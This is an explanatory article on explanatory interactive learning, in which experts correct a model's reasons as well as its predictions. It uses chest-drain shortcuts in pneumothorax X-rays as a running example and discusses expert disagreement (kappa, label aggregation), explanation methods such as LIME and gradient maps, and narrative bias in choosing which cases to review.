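# Interactive machine learning in which users correct a model's explanations, and what it can do when experts dispute the labels

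## How a model learns from corrected explanations

In explanatory interactive learning, a machine-learning model shows the reasons for its predictions, and a person can correct the reasons as well as the predictions. For example, a radiologist might agree with a program's diagnosis of a chest X-ray but object that the program used the wrong part of the image. The next round of training then uses that correction. Researchers devised the method for models that give correct answers based on bad evidence, a common failure in medical imaging. The method requires a person who knows both the right answer and the right reason for it. Medical specialists often disagree about one or the other, and in those cases it is much less clear how useful a correction is than how to apply it.

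### Learning from labels

Developers train most diagnostic models by supervised learning. They collect cases, label each one ("collapsed lung" or "no collapsed lung"), and run an algorithm that adjusts the model's internal parameters to reduce the total mismatch between predictions and labels. They then test the model on labelled cases they held back. Nothing in this procedure specifies what a collapsed lung looks like. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that if two features of the images reduce the mismatch equally well, training provides no basis for choosing between them.

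A medical expert's role in training a model usually ends once the cases are labelled. Interactive machine learning keeps the person involved during training. In *Power to the People*, Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues (2014) characterise it by small updates made immediately after the user responds to the model's output, so that the user can see the effect of each response. In active learning, the best-known variety, the expert still provides only labels, but an algorithm chooses which cases to label, typically those on which the model is least certain, so that fewer labels are needed.

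### A drain instead of a collapsed lung

A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, occurs when air gets into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on later X-rays. A model that detects the drain will get many collapsed lungs right without detecting the collapse, because the drain shows only that a doctor has already made the diagnosis. The drain is a *shortcut*, a feature that goes with the label in the training data but is no evidence for it.

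Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found a classifier doing this on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist who looked through the classifier's errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. The team then computed the AUC separately for collapsed lungs with and without a drain in the test set. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Since 80% of the collapsed lungs had a drain, the overall AUC mostly reflected the easier cases. The classifier did worse on the more dangerous cases, because a collapsed lung can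 kill if untreated but is usually harmless once treated with a drain.

Others have found the same gap. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) reports it on two datasets, with an AUC of 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without in one comparison. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) trained a neural network on 2,307 X-rays in which three quarters of the collapsed lungs had a drain and three quarters of the other images had none. On test images where drain and disease agreed, the AUC was 0.995. Where they conflicted (a drain without a collapse, or a collapse without a drain), it was 0.226, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the network was in effect ranking patients by the drain. The test set held only 100 images, but ten training runs gave nearly the same figures. Two large pretrained medical image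 models did better on the conflicting images, at 0.568 and 0.642, but still fell well short of the roughly 0.9 they reached when drain and disease agreed.

Ordinary testing misses this because the test cases usually come from the same source as the training cases, and the drain predicts the label equally well in both.

Adding more labels does little to stop a model from relying on a shortcut. Suppose the model answers "collapsed lung" for an X-ray that shows both a collapse and a drain. The correct label matches that answer, so it can't correct the model for relying on the drain. In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) state that, in general, feedback on the label can correct a model only when its prediction was wrong. Labels on exceptions, such as a collapse without a drain, do discourage the shortcut. But a quarter of the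 collapsed lungs in Kina and Petersen's training set had no drain, and the network still relied on the drain.

In some data, two possible rules never disagree. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, built a toy set of tiny coloured images like this. In each image, either the four corner pixels shared a colour and the three pixels at the top middle had three different colours, or neither was true. Their network learned the corner rule every time they retrained it. No number of labels could have moved it to the other rule, because both rules predicted every label correctly.

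Someone therefore has to tell the developer that a drain does not count as evidence of a pneumothorax, and the developer can then correct for it in several ways. Kina and Petersen rescaled their network's scores separately for X-rays with and without drains, which brought the AUC to 0.73 on both conflicting and agreeing images. This works only if the hospital knows whether each new image shows a drain. In Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues' (2026) *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, a clinician warned a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs programs) that drains might mislead a pneumothorax model. The agent trained a separate drain detector and used its output to rebalance the training data, among other measures. The model's dependence on drains, measured by partial correlation, fell from 0.53 to 0.07. Its AUC on drain-free X-rays rose in every cohort tested, including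 from 0.701 to 0.898 in one Japanese hospital's collection.

That clinician already knew about drains. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that many methods for dealing with shortcuts require such knowledge. Displaying a model's reasons can reveal a shortcut nobody has thought of yet, even from a single correct prediction, whereas the radiologist in 2019 had to find a pattern among the errors.

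### Planting a shortcut on purpose

To test whether a correction has worked, researchers need data with a known shortcut that they can disable. They build a *decoy dataset* by planting a feature in the training images that predicts the label, then removing or scrambling that feature in the test images.

Ross and colleagues made Decoy MNIST, a much-reused example, from a standard collection of handwritten digits. They put a four-by-four-pixel grey square in a randomly chosen corner of each image. In the training images, the square's brightness is 255 − 25*y* for the digit *y*, so a 0 gets a white square and a 9 a nearly black one. In the test images, the brightness is random. Their network scored 98% in training and 96% in testing on the unaltered digits, but 99.6% and 55% with the squares. A developer who looked only at the training score would have preferred the network misled by the squares.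 Friedrich and colleagues got a similar result with pictures of clothing, where test accuracy was 89.1% for a network trained without the squares and 58.3% for one trained with them.

Kina and Petersen's division of X-rays into agreeing and conflicting images serves much the same purpose with a real shortcut, but it required drain labels. More importantly here, decoy datasets also differ from medicine in that nobody disputes which digit an image shows, or that the grey square is irrelevant to it.

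### Four steps and three outcomes

Friedrich and colleagues break the training loop into four steps, which they name Select, Explain, Obtain and Revise.

*Select* picks a case to show the user. The choice can be random, manual or based on a rule such as the model's uncertainty. Selecting by uncertainty suits active learning, but here it may never show the user the cases that would expose the shortcut, because a model that has detected a drain is likely to be confident. Friedrich and colleagues selected cases at random in their own comparison of six correction methods.

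*Explain* produces the prediction and an explanation, which is a technical term here for a display of the parts of the input that most affected the output. A procedure computes which parts these are and, for an X-ray, typically shows them as a coloured overlay on the image. In the running example, the overlay would lie on the drain.

*Obtain* collects the user's label and, where necessary, a correction stating that part of the explanation is irrelevant, wrong or missing. The radiologist might cross out the region around the tube. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that people generally find it easier to identify a wrong reason than the right one, partly because most of an image is irrelevant. However, crossing out the tube steers the model away from it without directing the model to the edge of the lung.

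The *revise* step adds the case, its label and the correction to the training material and updates the model. The correction can change the data, for instance by adding copies of the X-ray with the drain region altered, or it can change the loss that training minimises, by adding a penalty for using the region that the user crossed out. The loop then returns to selection, until the expert's allotted time runs out or the model is good enough.

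At the third step, the user's task depends on what the model got right. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, distinguish three outcomes. When the prediction and the explanation are both correct, the model is *right for the right reasons* and the user does nothing. When the prediction is wrong, the user gives the correct label, as in active learning. Teso and Kersting treat the explanation as wrong too in this case, but they do not ask the user to correct it. When the prediction is correct but the explanation is wrong, as when the model correctly answers "collapsed lung" but its explanation highlights the drain, the model is *right for the wrong reasons* and the user corrects the explanation. Active learning cannot address this last outcome because it accepts only labels as feedback, and the label is already correct.

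Teso and Kersting tested how explanations affect people's judgment of a program by showing 17 students three training sessions with identical images, predictions and labels. Without explanations, 35% of the students thought the program had learned the correct rule. That rose to 65% when the explanations settled on the correct rule and fell to 12% when they never did. The group was tiny and the task artificial, but only the explanations could have caused these differences.

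### Where the idea came from

*Interactive Machine Learning* (Fails and Olsen, 2003) described Crayons, a tool for training image classifiers interactively by painting. The user brushed over some pixels to label them as foreground or background, the program divided the whole image accordingly, and the user corrected its mistakes by painting more labels.

People wanted to give more than that. Amershi and colleagues describe a 2007 study in which Simone Stumpf and others showed participants paper mock-ups of an email classifier's explanations and invited any comments that might help fix its mistakes. The participants gave about 500 pieces of feedback of many kinds. In *Explanatory Debugging* (2010), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues proposed treating the rules a system learns from its user as a program that the user should be able to debug. Their later prototype, EluciDebug, sorted email. It showed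 the words behind each decision and let the user raise or lower a word's importance, according to *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022). *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to personalize interactive machine learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) found that the approach increased participants' understanding of the system by 52% and let them correct its mistakes up to twice as efficiently as users of a traditional learning system.

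EluciDebug's simple classifier keeps separate weights for each word, so users could adjust those weights directly. A neural network has no single weight for "chest drain", so a correction has to change the network through training. Ross and colleagues showed one way to do this in 2017, using inputs that experts had marked as irrelevant. A year later, Teso and Kersting put corrections inside an active-learning loop that works with any classifier, and called this explanatory interactive learning.

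### When the user's answer is open to dispute

In their main experiments, Teso and Kersting used a simulated user that always gave the correct label and caught every irrelevant part of the explanation. They acknowledge that real corrections may be noisy or incomplete, and suggest giving them less weight. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, add the condition that the user be "sufficiently expert". Both qualifications concern users who miss a known correct answer, but in much of medicine there is no agreed correct answer. For example, *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, which compared a chest X-ray classifier with hospital doctors, reports separate results for one group of patients under each of four reference standards.

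One radiologist may read a faint line near the top of the lung on an X-ray as the edge of a small collapse, while another reads it as a fold of skin. Suppose the model answers "collapsed lung" and highlights the line. To the first radiologist, the model is right for the right reasons and needs no correction. To the second it is wrong, and the corrected label trains it toward the opposite answer. A third, who accepts the diagnosis because of other signs but distrusts the line, would call the same output right for the wrong reasons. The feedback the model gets therefore depends on which radiologist reviews it. Ross and colleagues' definition of "right for the right reasons" has the same weakness, because it requires the model's rules to generalise well and to conform to what domain experts know, which assumes that the experts agree.

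Experts who dispute a diagnosis can still agree on corrections that rule out irrelevant evidence. All of these radiologists would presumably accept that a chest drain is not a sign of a collapse, even if they disagree about the line. But a correction that points to the right evidence may be as disputed as the label itself.

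## Why expert labels disagree and how they are combined

Before training a model on expert labels, developers need to know how much the experts agree. The share of cases to which two experts give the same label overstates their agreement, because two people who guess will also match on many cases. *Kappa* is a measure of agreement that corrects for these chance matches.

Suppose two radiologists read the same 100 chest X-rays for a collapsed lung:

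| | Second radiologist: collapse | Second radiologist: no collapse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First radiologist: collapse | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| First radiologist: no collapse | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 80 X-rays (20 plus 60). But each of them reports a collapse in 30% of the X-rays. If they had scattered those reports at random, both would have reported a collapse on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of X-rays and both would have reported none on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, which makes 58% agreement by chance. Kappa divides the agreement they achieved above chance by the most they could have achieved above chance:

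κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

A kappa of 1 means full agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less than expected by chance. Cohen's kappa compares two raters, and Fleiss' kappa covers larger groups.

Kappa tends to be low when almost every case gets the same answer. If each radiologist had reported only 12 collapses, and they had agreed on two of them, they would still have agreed on 80 X-rays. But chance alone would have produced 79% agreement, so kappa would be 0.05. Similarly, in *Independent Multicentre Validation of the 'Six-Point' Model for Malignant Transformation Risk* (2025), a study of precancerous changes in the mouth, pathologists agreed fully on 91% of samples about whether the cell nuclei were abnormally dark, yet kappa was 0.33. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to how common a finding is, was 0.94. Kappas from different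 studies are therefore only roughly comparable. The adjectives researchers use to describe them are even less comparable, since a kappa of 0.25 is "minimal" agreement on one scale and "fair" on another.

### Agreement in different specialties

Doctors usually treat a pathologist's reading of a biopsy as the reference test for diagnosing cancer. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) had 115 US pathologists each read 60 breast biopsies from a set of 240, and compared their diagnoses with those of a panel of three leading specialists. The pathologists agreed with the panel in 75.3% of readings. Agreement was 96% for invasive cancer but only 48% for atypia, an abnormal cell growth that is not cancer but raises the risk of it.

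The panel's three members, working separately, also disagreed on 60 of the 240 biopsies, which they then settled by discussion. In 17 of those 60 cases, their final diagnosis differed from the participating pathologists' most common one. The reference test therefore has limited reliability, because another qualified reader may give a different answer. Its validity, meaning whether the answer corresponds to the disease, is a separate problem. Elmore and colleagues point out that the appearance of breast tissue varies continuously from benign to malignant, and that the diagnostic categories impose boundaries on this range. Even perfect agreement among pathologists would not show that the boundaries are in the right place.

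Pathologists also disagree about melanoma, a skin cancer. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*, Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025) asked eight expert pathologists to diagnose 792 suspicious skin lesions from German university hospitals. The pathologists' agreement (kappa) was 0.70 overall but 0.43 for non-invasive melanomas, which are still confined to the outermost layer of skin. All eight agreed on only 10 of the 73 lesions in that category. In 14.9% of cases, the panel's diagnosis differed from the hospital's biopsy diagnosis, which a developer would normally have taken as the correct label.

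Another melanoma study, *Variabilidad interobservador en el análisis histológico del melanoma* (Sanz-Motilva, Martorell and colleagues, 2025), measured how well two teams agreed on the microscopic features of tumours already known to be melanomas, 55 of them usable. The average kappa across those features was 0.5, ranging from 0.8 for a polyp-like shape down to 0.2 for pleomorphism, or variation in the size and shape of the cells. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues, 2025) cites the 0.5 as evidence that biopsy diagnosis is only moderately reliable, but the figure does not measure agreement on a diagnosis. Agreement on features is more useful to know for corrected explanations, because a pathologist who corrects a model's reasons would be correcting it about features of this kind.

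Experts may also disagree on what to ignore. In *Towards a New Standard* (2025), two pathologists examined microscope images of breast tissue for use during cancer surgery. They nearly always agreed on whether a tumour was present (kappa 0.94), but their kappa was 0.36 on whether an image contained artefacts, which are flaws from preparing or imaging the tissue. Their raw agreement on artefacts was 84%, so the kappa is low partly because one answer was much more common than the other.

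Psychiatrists cannot check a diagnosis against a biopsy. Regier and others tested the DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders, by having two clinicians interview the same patient on separate occasions at 11 academic centres (*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*, 2013). Agreement between the clinicians, measured by kappa, was 0.28 for major depressive disorder, according to *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders*. It was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder and 0.78 for major neurocognitive disorder, a category that includes dementia, according to *DSM-5*, a collection of psychiatrists' views on the manual. Some of the disagreement about depression may come from changes in the patients. David Kupfer, who led the DSM-5 task force, noted in Psychiatric News (2012) that symptoms of depression and anxiety can fluctuate over several weeks,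 so the second clinician may have met a patient in a different state. The editorial *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5* attributes more of the disagreement to the criteria, which leave the overlap between depression and anxiety unresolved. A separate diagnosis for the mixture of the two had a kappa of 0.

*The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (2023), by Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, cites an even lower kappa for a common disease. In a 2012 study by Xia and Yetisgen-Yildiz, clinicians looking for pneumonia in written chest X-ray reports reached a kappa of 0.085, which is agreement barely above chance.

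### Errors and ambiguity

Sylolypavan and colleagues trace inconsistent labels to four sources: poor information or unclear guidelines, insufficient expertise, slips, and differences in judgement or bias.

Information often arrives after the first diagnosis. In a study of US veterans' hospitals reported in ACDIS's *Patient records with pneumonia have high rates of uncertainty, study shows*, more than half of inpatient pneumonia diagnoses changed between the emergency department and discharge. People who label data may never get information that arrives later. Haggenmüller and colleagues' panel, for example, worked without the special stains that help pathologists identify cell types. One of the eight hospitals routinely used such stains in doubtful cases and required two people to confirm every melanoma. Its diagnoses differed from the panel's in 5.7% of cases, against 17.5% to 19.3% at the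 other hospitals with enough cases to compare. The stains and the second reader are a plausible explanation, though the hospital may have differed in other ways.

Differences in guidelines explained little of the disagreement in one comparison. In *Variability in grading of ductal carcinoma in situ* (2021), nine Dutch, British and American pathologists graded an early form of breast cancer in 425 women. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.50, and adjusting for the different national guidelines raised it only to 0.53. Experience had some effect in Elmore and colleagues' study, where pathologists who read fewer breast biopsies a week disagreed with the panel more often. But even highly experienced experts can differ widely. Haggenmüller and colleagues' eight experts had a median of 34 years in practice, yet one diagnosed non-invasive melanoma in 4.7% of the lesions and another in 18.6%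 of the same lesions.

The important distinction for training a model is between annotation error and inherent ambiguity. An *annotation error* is a label given for an invalid reason, which the expert would withdraw on reflection, such as a diagnosis made after misreading a scan. *Inherent ambiguity* is disagreement that remains because the available information fits more than one answer. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, draw a similar though slightly broader distinction. They argue that more annotators, better training and better labelling tools can reduce uncertainty from the labelling process, but generally cannot resolve uncertainty from limited information. Asking the experts to settle their differences has the same limit, because discussion adds no detail to a blurred photograph.

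El Sheikh, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, came close to observing both kinds. Thirteen breast pathologists judged whether ten biopsies, chosen because they were difficult, showed atypia. Their agreement (kappa) rose from 0.22 to 0.6 after two meetings to discuss the cases. A biopsy that had divided them nine to four became unanimous, perhaps because the minority had missed something. Another remained split, seven to six before the meetings and five to four after, when fewer people voted. On a third, the majority reversed, from ten to three in favour of atypia to six to three against it. Discussion can correct errors or simply bring people round to a colleague's view, and the votes don't show which happened.

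The pathologists' reasons also conflicted. Some saw a loss of polarity, where cells no longer line up in an orderly way, as a sign of atypia, and others saw it as a sign of its absence. If a model highlighted that feature, they could correct the model in opposite ways.

A *contested label* is one that qualified experts disagree about and that no available test can settle. One cannot tell from the votes alone whether the disagreement results from error or ambiguity. The experts' written reasons can help distinguish error from ambiguity.

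### Eleven consultants and eleven models

Sylolypavan and colleagues studied how disagreement among experts affects the models trained on their labels. They used labels from 11 intensive-care consultants at the Queen Elizabeth University Hospital in Glasgow, who had each graded the same 60 patient records from A (stable) to E (severely unstable). Each record held six values: the doses of adrenaline and noradrenaline, two drugs that support blood pressure; the proportion of oxygen in the air the patient was breathing; blood oxygen level; blood pressure; and heart rate.

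The team trained a separate random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, on each consultant's labels. All 11 models had the same inputs and training method, so only the labels differed systematically. The team then ran the models on 2,600 records from a hospital in Bern, half from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive and half from the last hour before a patient died. Cohen's kappa between pairs of models averaged 0.255 and ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. Agreement was lower for patients who left alive (Fleiss' kappa 0.174) than for those who died (0.267). Whether a patient appeared ready to leave would therefore have depended heavily on whose labels the hospital had used.

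The models also relied on different variables. The team calculated each variable's importance, meaning how much it helped the model separate the grades. For an A grade, noradrenaline mattered most in Consultant 4's model and inspired oxygen in Consultant 2's, while Consultant 10's model used both. This suggests that the consultants weighed the evidence differently, but only indirectly, because nobody asked them for their reasons. Sixty records are also very few for learning five grades. If patients on high doses of noradrenaline also tend to need more oxygen, small differences in the labels could change which of the two variables a model relied on.

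Hospitals often let the most senior person settle a dispute, so the team looked for a "super expert" whose labels would be better than everyone else's. Because the consultants were anonymous, the team had to do this indirectly. They measured how well each model reproduced its own consultant's labels on Glasgow records held out of training, and checked whether the models that did this best also did best in Bern. The correlation was 0.51. In a second test with five hours of data per patient, it was 0.64 or −0.51, depending on how the team converted grades into outcomes. They concluded that a super expert may not always exist. But a consultant can apply a rule consistently and still be wrong, and 11 models are too few for a firm conclusion, so failing to find a super expert here isn't evidence that there was none.

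They also trained a model on the majority label for each record. On the Bern data, it scored 0.254 on a version of the F1 measure that amounts to the share of records classified correctly. When only the consultants whose labels were easiest to learn voted, the score was 0.438, better than almost every individual consultant's model. They recommend checking how easily a model can learn each expert's labels before combining them.

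Both scores are poor, however, since a model that answered A for every patient would have scored 0.5. The models did worse because the test accepted only A for a patient who left alive and E for one who died, so every B, C or D counted as a mistake. This may have especially lowered the score for majority voting, since a few votes for an extreme grade are easily outnumbered by votes for the middle ones. The restricted vote was only slightly better than the full one when the team used five hours of data and counted an average grade of up to C as leaving alive and D or above as dying. The study is good evidence that different experts' labels produce different models, but much weaker evidence about which way of combining labels is best.

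### Ways of combining labels

*Majority voting* gives each case the label that experts chose most often. It requires no knowledge of the experts, and it works well if each is usually right and they make their mistakes independently. But it discards the minority's view and the size of the majority. As Lionetti and colleagues point out, a case that six of ten experts call positive gets the same label as one that all ten call positive.

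With *adjudication*, a further or more senior expert decides the cases that the others cannot. Haggenmüller and colleagues' panel had no majority for 72 lesions, so its most experienced member chose their labels. That pathologist diagnosed invasive melanoma more often than anyone else on the panel, and non-invasive melanoma less often, and labeled 37 of the 72 lesions as invasive melanomas and 6 as non-invasive ones. Those labels may be right, but the labels on the hardest cases then depend on one person's threshold, and they don't show that the panel disagreed.

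*Reliability weighting* counts some experts' votes for more than others'. Suppose one expert who is right 90% of the time says that a case is positive, and two who are right 60% of the time say that it is negative. Before anyone votes, positive and negative are equally likely. A majority vote makes the case negative. To weight the votes, calculate how likely this pattern would be under each answer, assuming that the experts err independently and are equally accurate on positive and negative cases:

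- If the case is positive, the first expert is right and the other two are wrong: 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144.
- If the case is negative, the first expert is wrong and the other two are right: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036.

The probability that the case is positive is 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8. Six of the weaker experts would all have to say negative to outweigh the stronger one. The starting probability also matters. If only one case in ten were positive, the same three votes would give a probability of about 0.31.

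It is hard to know how accurate each expert is. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a way to estimate this without an answer key. Their algorithm starts with a rough guess at the labels, estimates each expert's error rates from those labels, uses the error rates to improve the labels, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. But because the method judges experts largely by how well they agree with the others, it will discount the votes of someone who is right where colleagues share a mistake. When labels are contested, no decisive test can reveal this error. Stutz and colleagues consider reliability so hard to estimate that they leave it as an adjustable setting and examine how the results change with it.

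A *soft label* records how opinion is divided as a distribution over the answers, such as 60% malignant and 40% benign. The model learns to reproduce this distribution instead of a single answer. In the example above, counting votes equally gives a soft label of 33% positive, and weighting them gives 80%. The first figure is the share of experts who chose positive, while the second estimates how likely that answer is to be correct, so a developer has to decide which one the model should learn. A percentage also leaves out the number of votes, so two out of three looks the same as 20 out of 30. Stutz and colleagues therefore calculate a range of plausible distributions, which narrows as votes accumulate. Soft labels can also be used to score models, as Lionetti and colleagues do. They write that evidence still has to be collected on whether training with such uncertainty improves the scores.

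Neither soft labels nor the other methods record why the experts disagreed. A 60–40 split could come from four mistaken labels out of ten or from a scan that fits both diagnoses. Experts who gave the same label may also have had different reasons for it, as Consultants 2 and 4 seem to have had for their A grades. They could therefore still disagree about how to correct a model's explanation.

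## What the model shows and what the user can mark

Specialists can correct only the reasons that a model displays, and the form of the display limits how they can respond. Teso and colleagues survey explanations built from parts of the input, named concepts, rules or training examples. The table lists the responses that each form allows, with invented medical examples.

| What the model shows | Example | What the user can reply |
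|---|---|---|
| Word weights | "Opacity" in a written X-ray report counts strongly toward pneumonia | The word is irrelevant, it should count for more or less, or another word is missing |
| Highlighted image regions | A coloured overlay on a chest drain | The region is irrelevant, or the model should have used a different one |
| Named concepts | "Irregular border: present" counts toward melanoma | The concept is wrong (the border is regular), or it should count for more or less |
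| Rules | "If the patient is over 60 and has a fever, predict pneumonia" | A condition is wrong, unnecessary or missing |
| Training examples | An earlier X-ray labelled "collapsed lung" | The earlier label is wrong, or the case should have less influence here |

Highlighted regions are the least precise of these explanations. Teso and colleagues point out that if an overlay covers a red sports car, the prediction may depend on the object being a car, a sports car or red. Likewise, an overlay on a faint line in an X-ray doesn't show whether the model treats the line as the edge of a lung. Concepts and rules are more specific, which also makes disputes easier to see. Two experts may edit the same rule in contradictory ways, and someone then has to resolve the conflict. Training examples suit doctors, who learn to reason from earlier cases, but correcting an example often means changing its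 label, which may be as disputed as the new case's.

### Gradient maps and LIME

A gradient map is based on each pixel's gradient, the rate at which the model's score for "collapsed lung" changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter. If brightening a pixel in the drain by 0.01 raises the score by 0.02, its gradient is 2. If the same change to a pixel in the shoulder raises the score by only 0.0001, its gradient is 0.01. The program calculates all the gradients in one backward pass through the network, much as it does in training, and colours the pixels with the largest ones. This is fast, but it works only if the model's output varies smoothly with its input. Gradients also describe only tiny changes, so a feature the model relies on can have a gradient near zero if the score has already levelled off. Grad-CAM, a common variant, uses gradients at a late layer of an image network and produces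 a coarser map.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) works with any model, because it only needs to run the model on altered inputs. For an X-ray, it does the following:

1. Divide the image into patches.
2. Make many copies with random patches hidden, and record the model's score for each copy.
3. Fit a simple weighted sum that predicts the score from which patches are visible, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original.
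4. Display the patches with the largest weights.

If the score averages 0.9 when the drain is visible and 0.4 when it is hidden, regardless of which other patches are hidden, the drain's weight is about 0.5. The weighted sum is a *local surrogate model*, a simple model that approximates the real one only for inputs close to this X-ray. LIME is slower than a gradient map, and two runs can highlight different patches because each run hides patches at random.

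Editing a surrogate does not change the model it imitates. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) notes that a system must therefore translate the user's adjustments back into the original model.

### Editing an email classifier

EluciDebug, the email sorter from 2015, displayed the classifier's own word weights, so it needed no such translation. The classifier estimated how often each word occurs in each folder's messages and combined those frequencies to score a new message. When a user dragged a word's bar upward for one folder, the program added imaginary occurrences of the word to that folder's count. It rescaled these as new labels arrived so that the correction did not fade.

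*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to personalize interactive machine learning* describes an experiment with 77 people who had little or no programming experience. Each had 30 minutes to make a program sort messages about hockey and baseball as accurately as possible, starting from five labelled messages on each topic and 1,185 unlabelled ones. Forty participants used the full version, which showed the words and folder sizes behind each prediction and let them add, remove or reweight words as well as label messages. The other 37 could only label messages.

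The group with explanations labelled an average of 47 messages each, against 182 in the other group, but also added about 34 words, removed 8 and adjusted word weights 18 times. Their classifiers ended with an average F1 of 0.85, against 0.77. F1 combines two measures, the share of messages assigned to a topic that belong there and the share of that topic's messages that the classifier finds, and a perfect score is 1. Each action improved F1 by 0.34% with explanations and 0.16% without. The claim that users corrected mistakes up to twice as efficiently is based on this difference.

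That comparison used a classifier limited to ten words unless the user added more. When the researchers retrained the classifiers on every word in the messages each participant had labelled, the labelling-only group, which had supplied almost four times as many labels, scored higher, at 0.94 against 0.87. For the same number of actions, the group with explanations always did at least as well. Correcting words therefore seems most useful where labels are scarce or expensive, as they are when a specialist has to supply them, while plain labelling may work better where labelling takes seconds.

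The 52% gain in understanding was measured with a questionnaire that asked why a similar classifier would sort 12 short messages as it did. The group with explanations averaged 15.8 points out of 24, and the other group averaged 10.4. Most of the difference came from words with no obvious connection to the topic. But only the group with explanations could see a chart of the classifier's words while answering, so the 52% partly reflects having an explanation available, as well as what people had learned from using the program. Few people in either group understood the effect of folder size, although the full version displayed it.

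Each participant trained their own classifier on topics that nobody disputes. One of the study's design principles is always to honour the user's feedback. A hospital could not do this with a shared model if two pathologists dragged the same bar in opposite directions, as might happen with the breast pathologists who disagreed about whether loss of polarity is evidence for or against atypia.

### Ruling out a wrong reason

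A radiologist can reject a chest drain as evidence of a collapsed lung for the same reason on every X-ray that shows one. Marking the right evidence is slow because the radiologist has to find where the collapse shows in each patient. *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision* (2023) calls pixel-by-pixel marking of every image in a skin-lesion dataset too expensive.

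Ruling out one wrong reason still leaves all the others available. Patients with drains might also be more likely to have monitoring wires on their chests, or to have been X-rayed lying down. A model that can no longer use the drain may use the wires instead. Training will favour the edge of the lung only if that edge predicts the labels better than the remaining shortcuts do.

Marking the right region does not reliably solve this either, because a model can use both the right region and the shortcut. Friedrich and colleagues tested a method called HINT, which rewards a network for using the parts of an image that the user marks as relevant. On digits with planted grey squares, HINT raised test accuracy from 78.9% to 96.6%. On pictures of clothing with the same squares, accuracy was 58.2% with HINT and 58.3% with no correction. *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL* (Friedrich, Steinmann and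 Kersting, 2023) reports later experiments that combined the reward with a penalty for using the squares. Accuracy on the clothing rose to 89.4%, the same as with the penalty alone.

### Choosing which cases to review

An expert has time to review only a few cases, and the choice of cases affects both their corrections and their opinion of the model. Teso and Kersting warn that a model's explanations can be arbitrarily bad early in training, so an expert may spend time correcting reasons that further training would soon have removed anyway. Later in training, the explanations may look too good.

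Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning*, demonstrate this with an artificial dataset of 941 blue points and 100 red ones. The red points form 25 small clusters in a grid, with blue points scattered everywhere else. A classifier trained on only a few of the red clusters labels the others blue with high confidence. If the program selects the cases on which the classifier is least certain for the user to check, it keeps choosing points around the clusters already found. The user sees correct predictions with sensible explanations and concludes that the classifier works, while most of the red clusters remain undetected. Popordanoska and colleagues call this *narrative bias*. A diagnostic model could fail in the same way if it had learned to recognize one form of a rare disease and labeled the other forms healthy with high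 confidence.

Their fuller paper, *Machine Guides, Human Supervises* (2020), measures the bias as the classifier's F1 on the cases shown to the user minus its F1 on a test set. Choosing uncertain cases produced a bias of 0.34 on the artificial data. But the bias was negative on 12 of 15 ordinary datasets, presumably because uncertain cases are harder than average. It became positive on all 15 after the researchers planted clusters of serious mistakes that the classifier would make with confidence. Reviewing uncertain cases is therefore misleading mainly when a model is confidently wrong, which may well happen when it relies on a shortcut.

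Their proposed remedy, *explanatory guided learning*, shows the user a summary of the whole model and lets the user choose the cases. After each round of training, the program fits a small decision tree that imitates the classifier, then turns the tree into rules, usually 5 to 30. The user looks for a wrong rule, or a wrong prediction among the cases a rule covers, and supplies a correctly labelled case that contradicts it. One rule from a hepatitis dataset predicted death for patients aged 39 to 48 whose level of alkaline phosphatase, a liver enzyme, was above 73. A doctor can assess that rule quickly, but might need to see many single-case explanations to notice the pattern.

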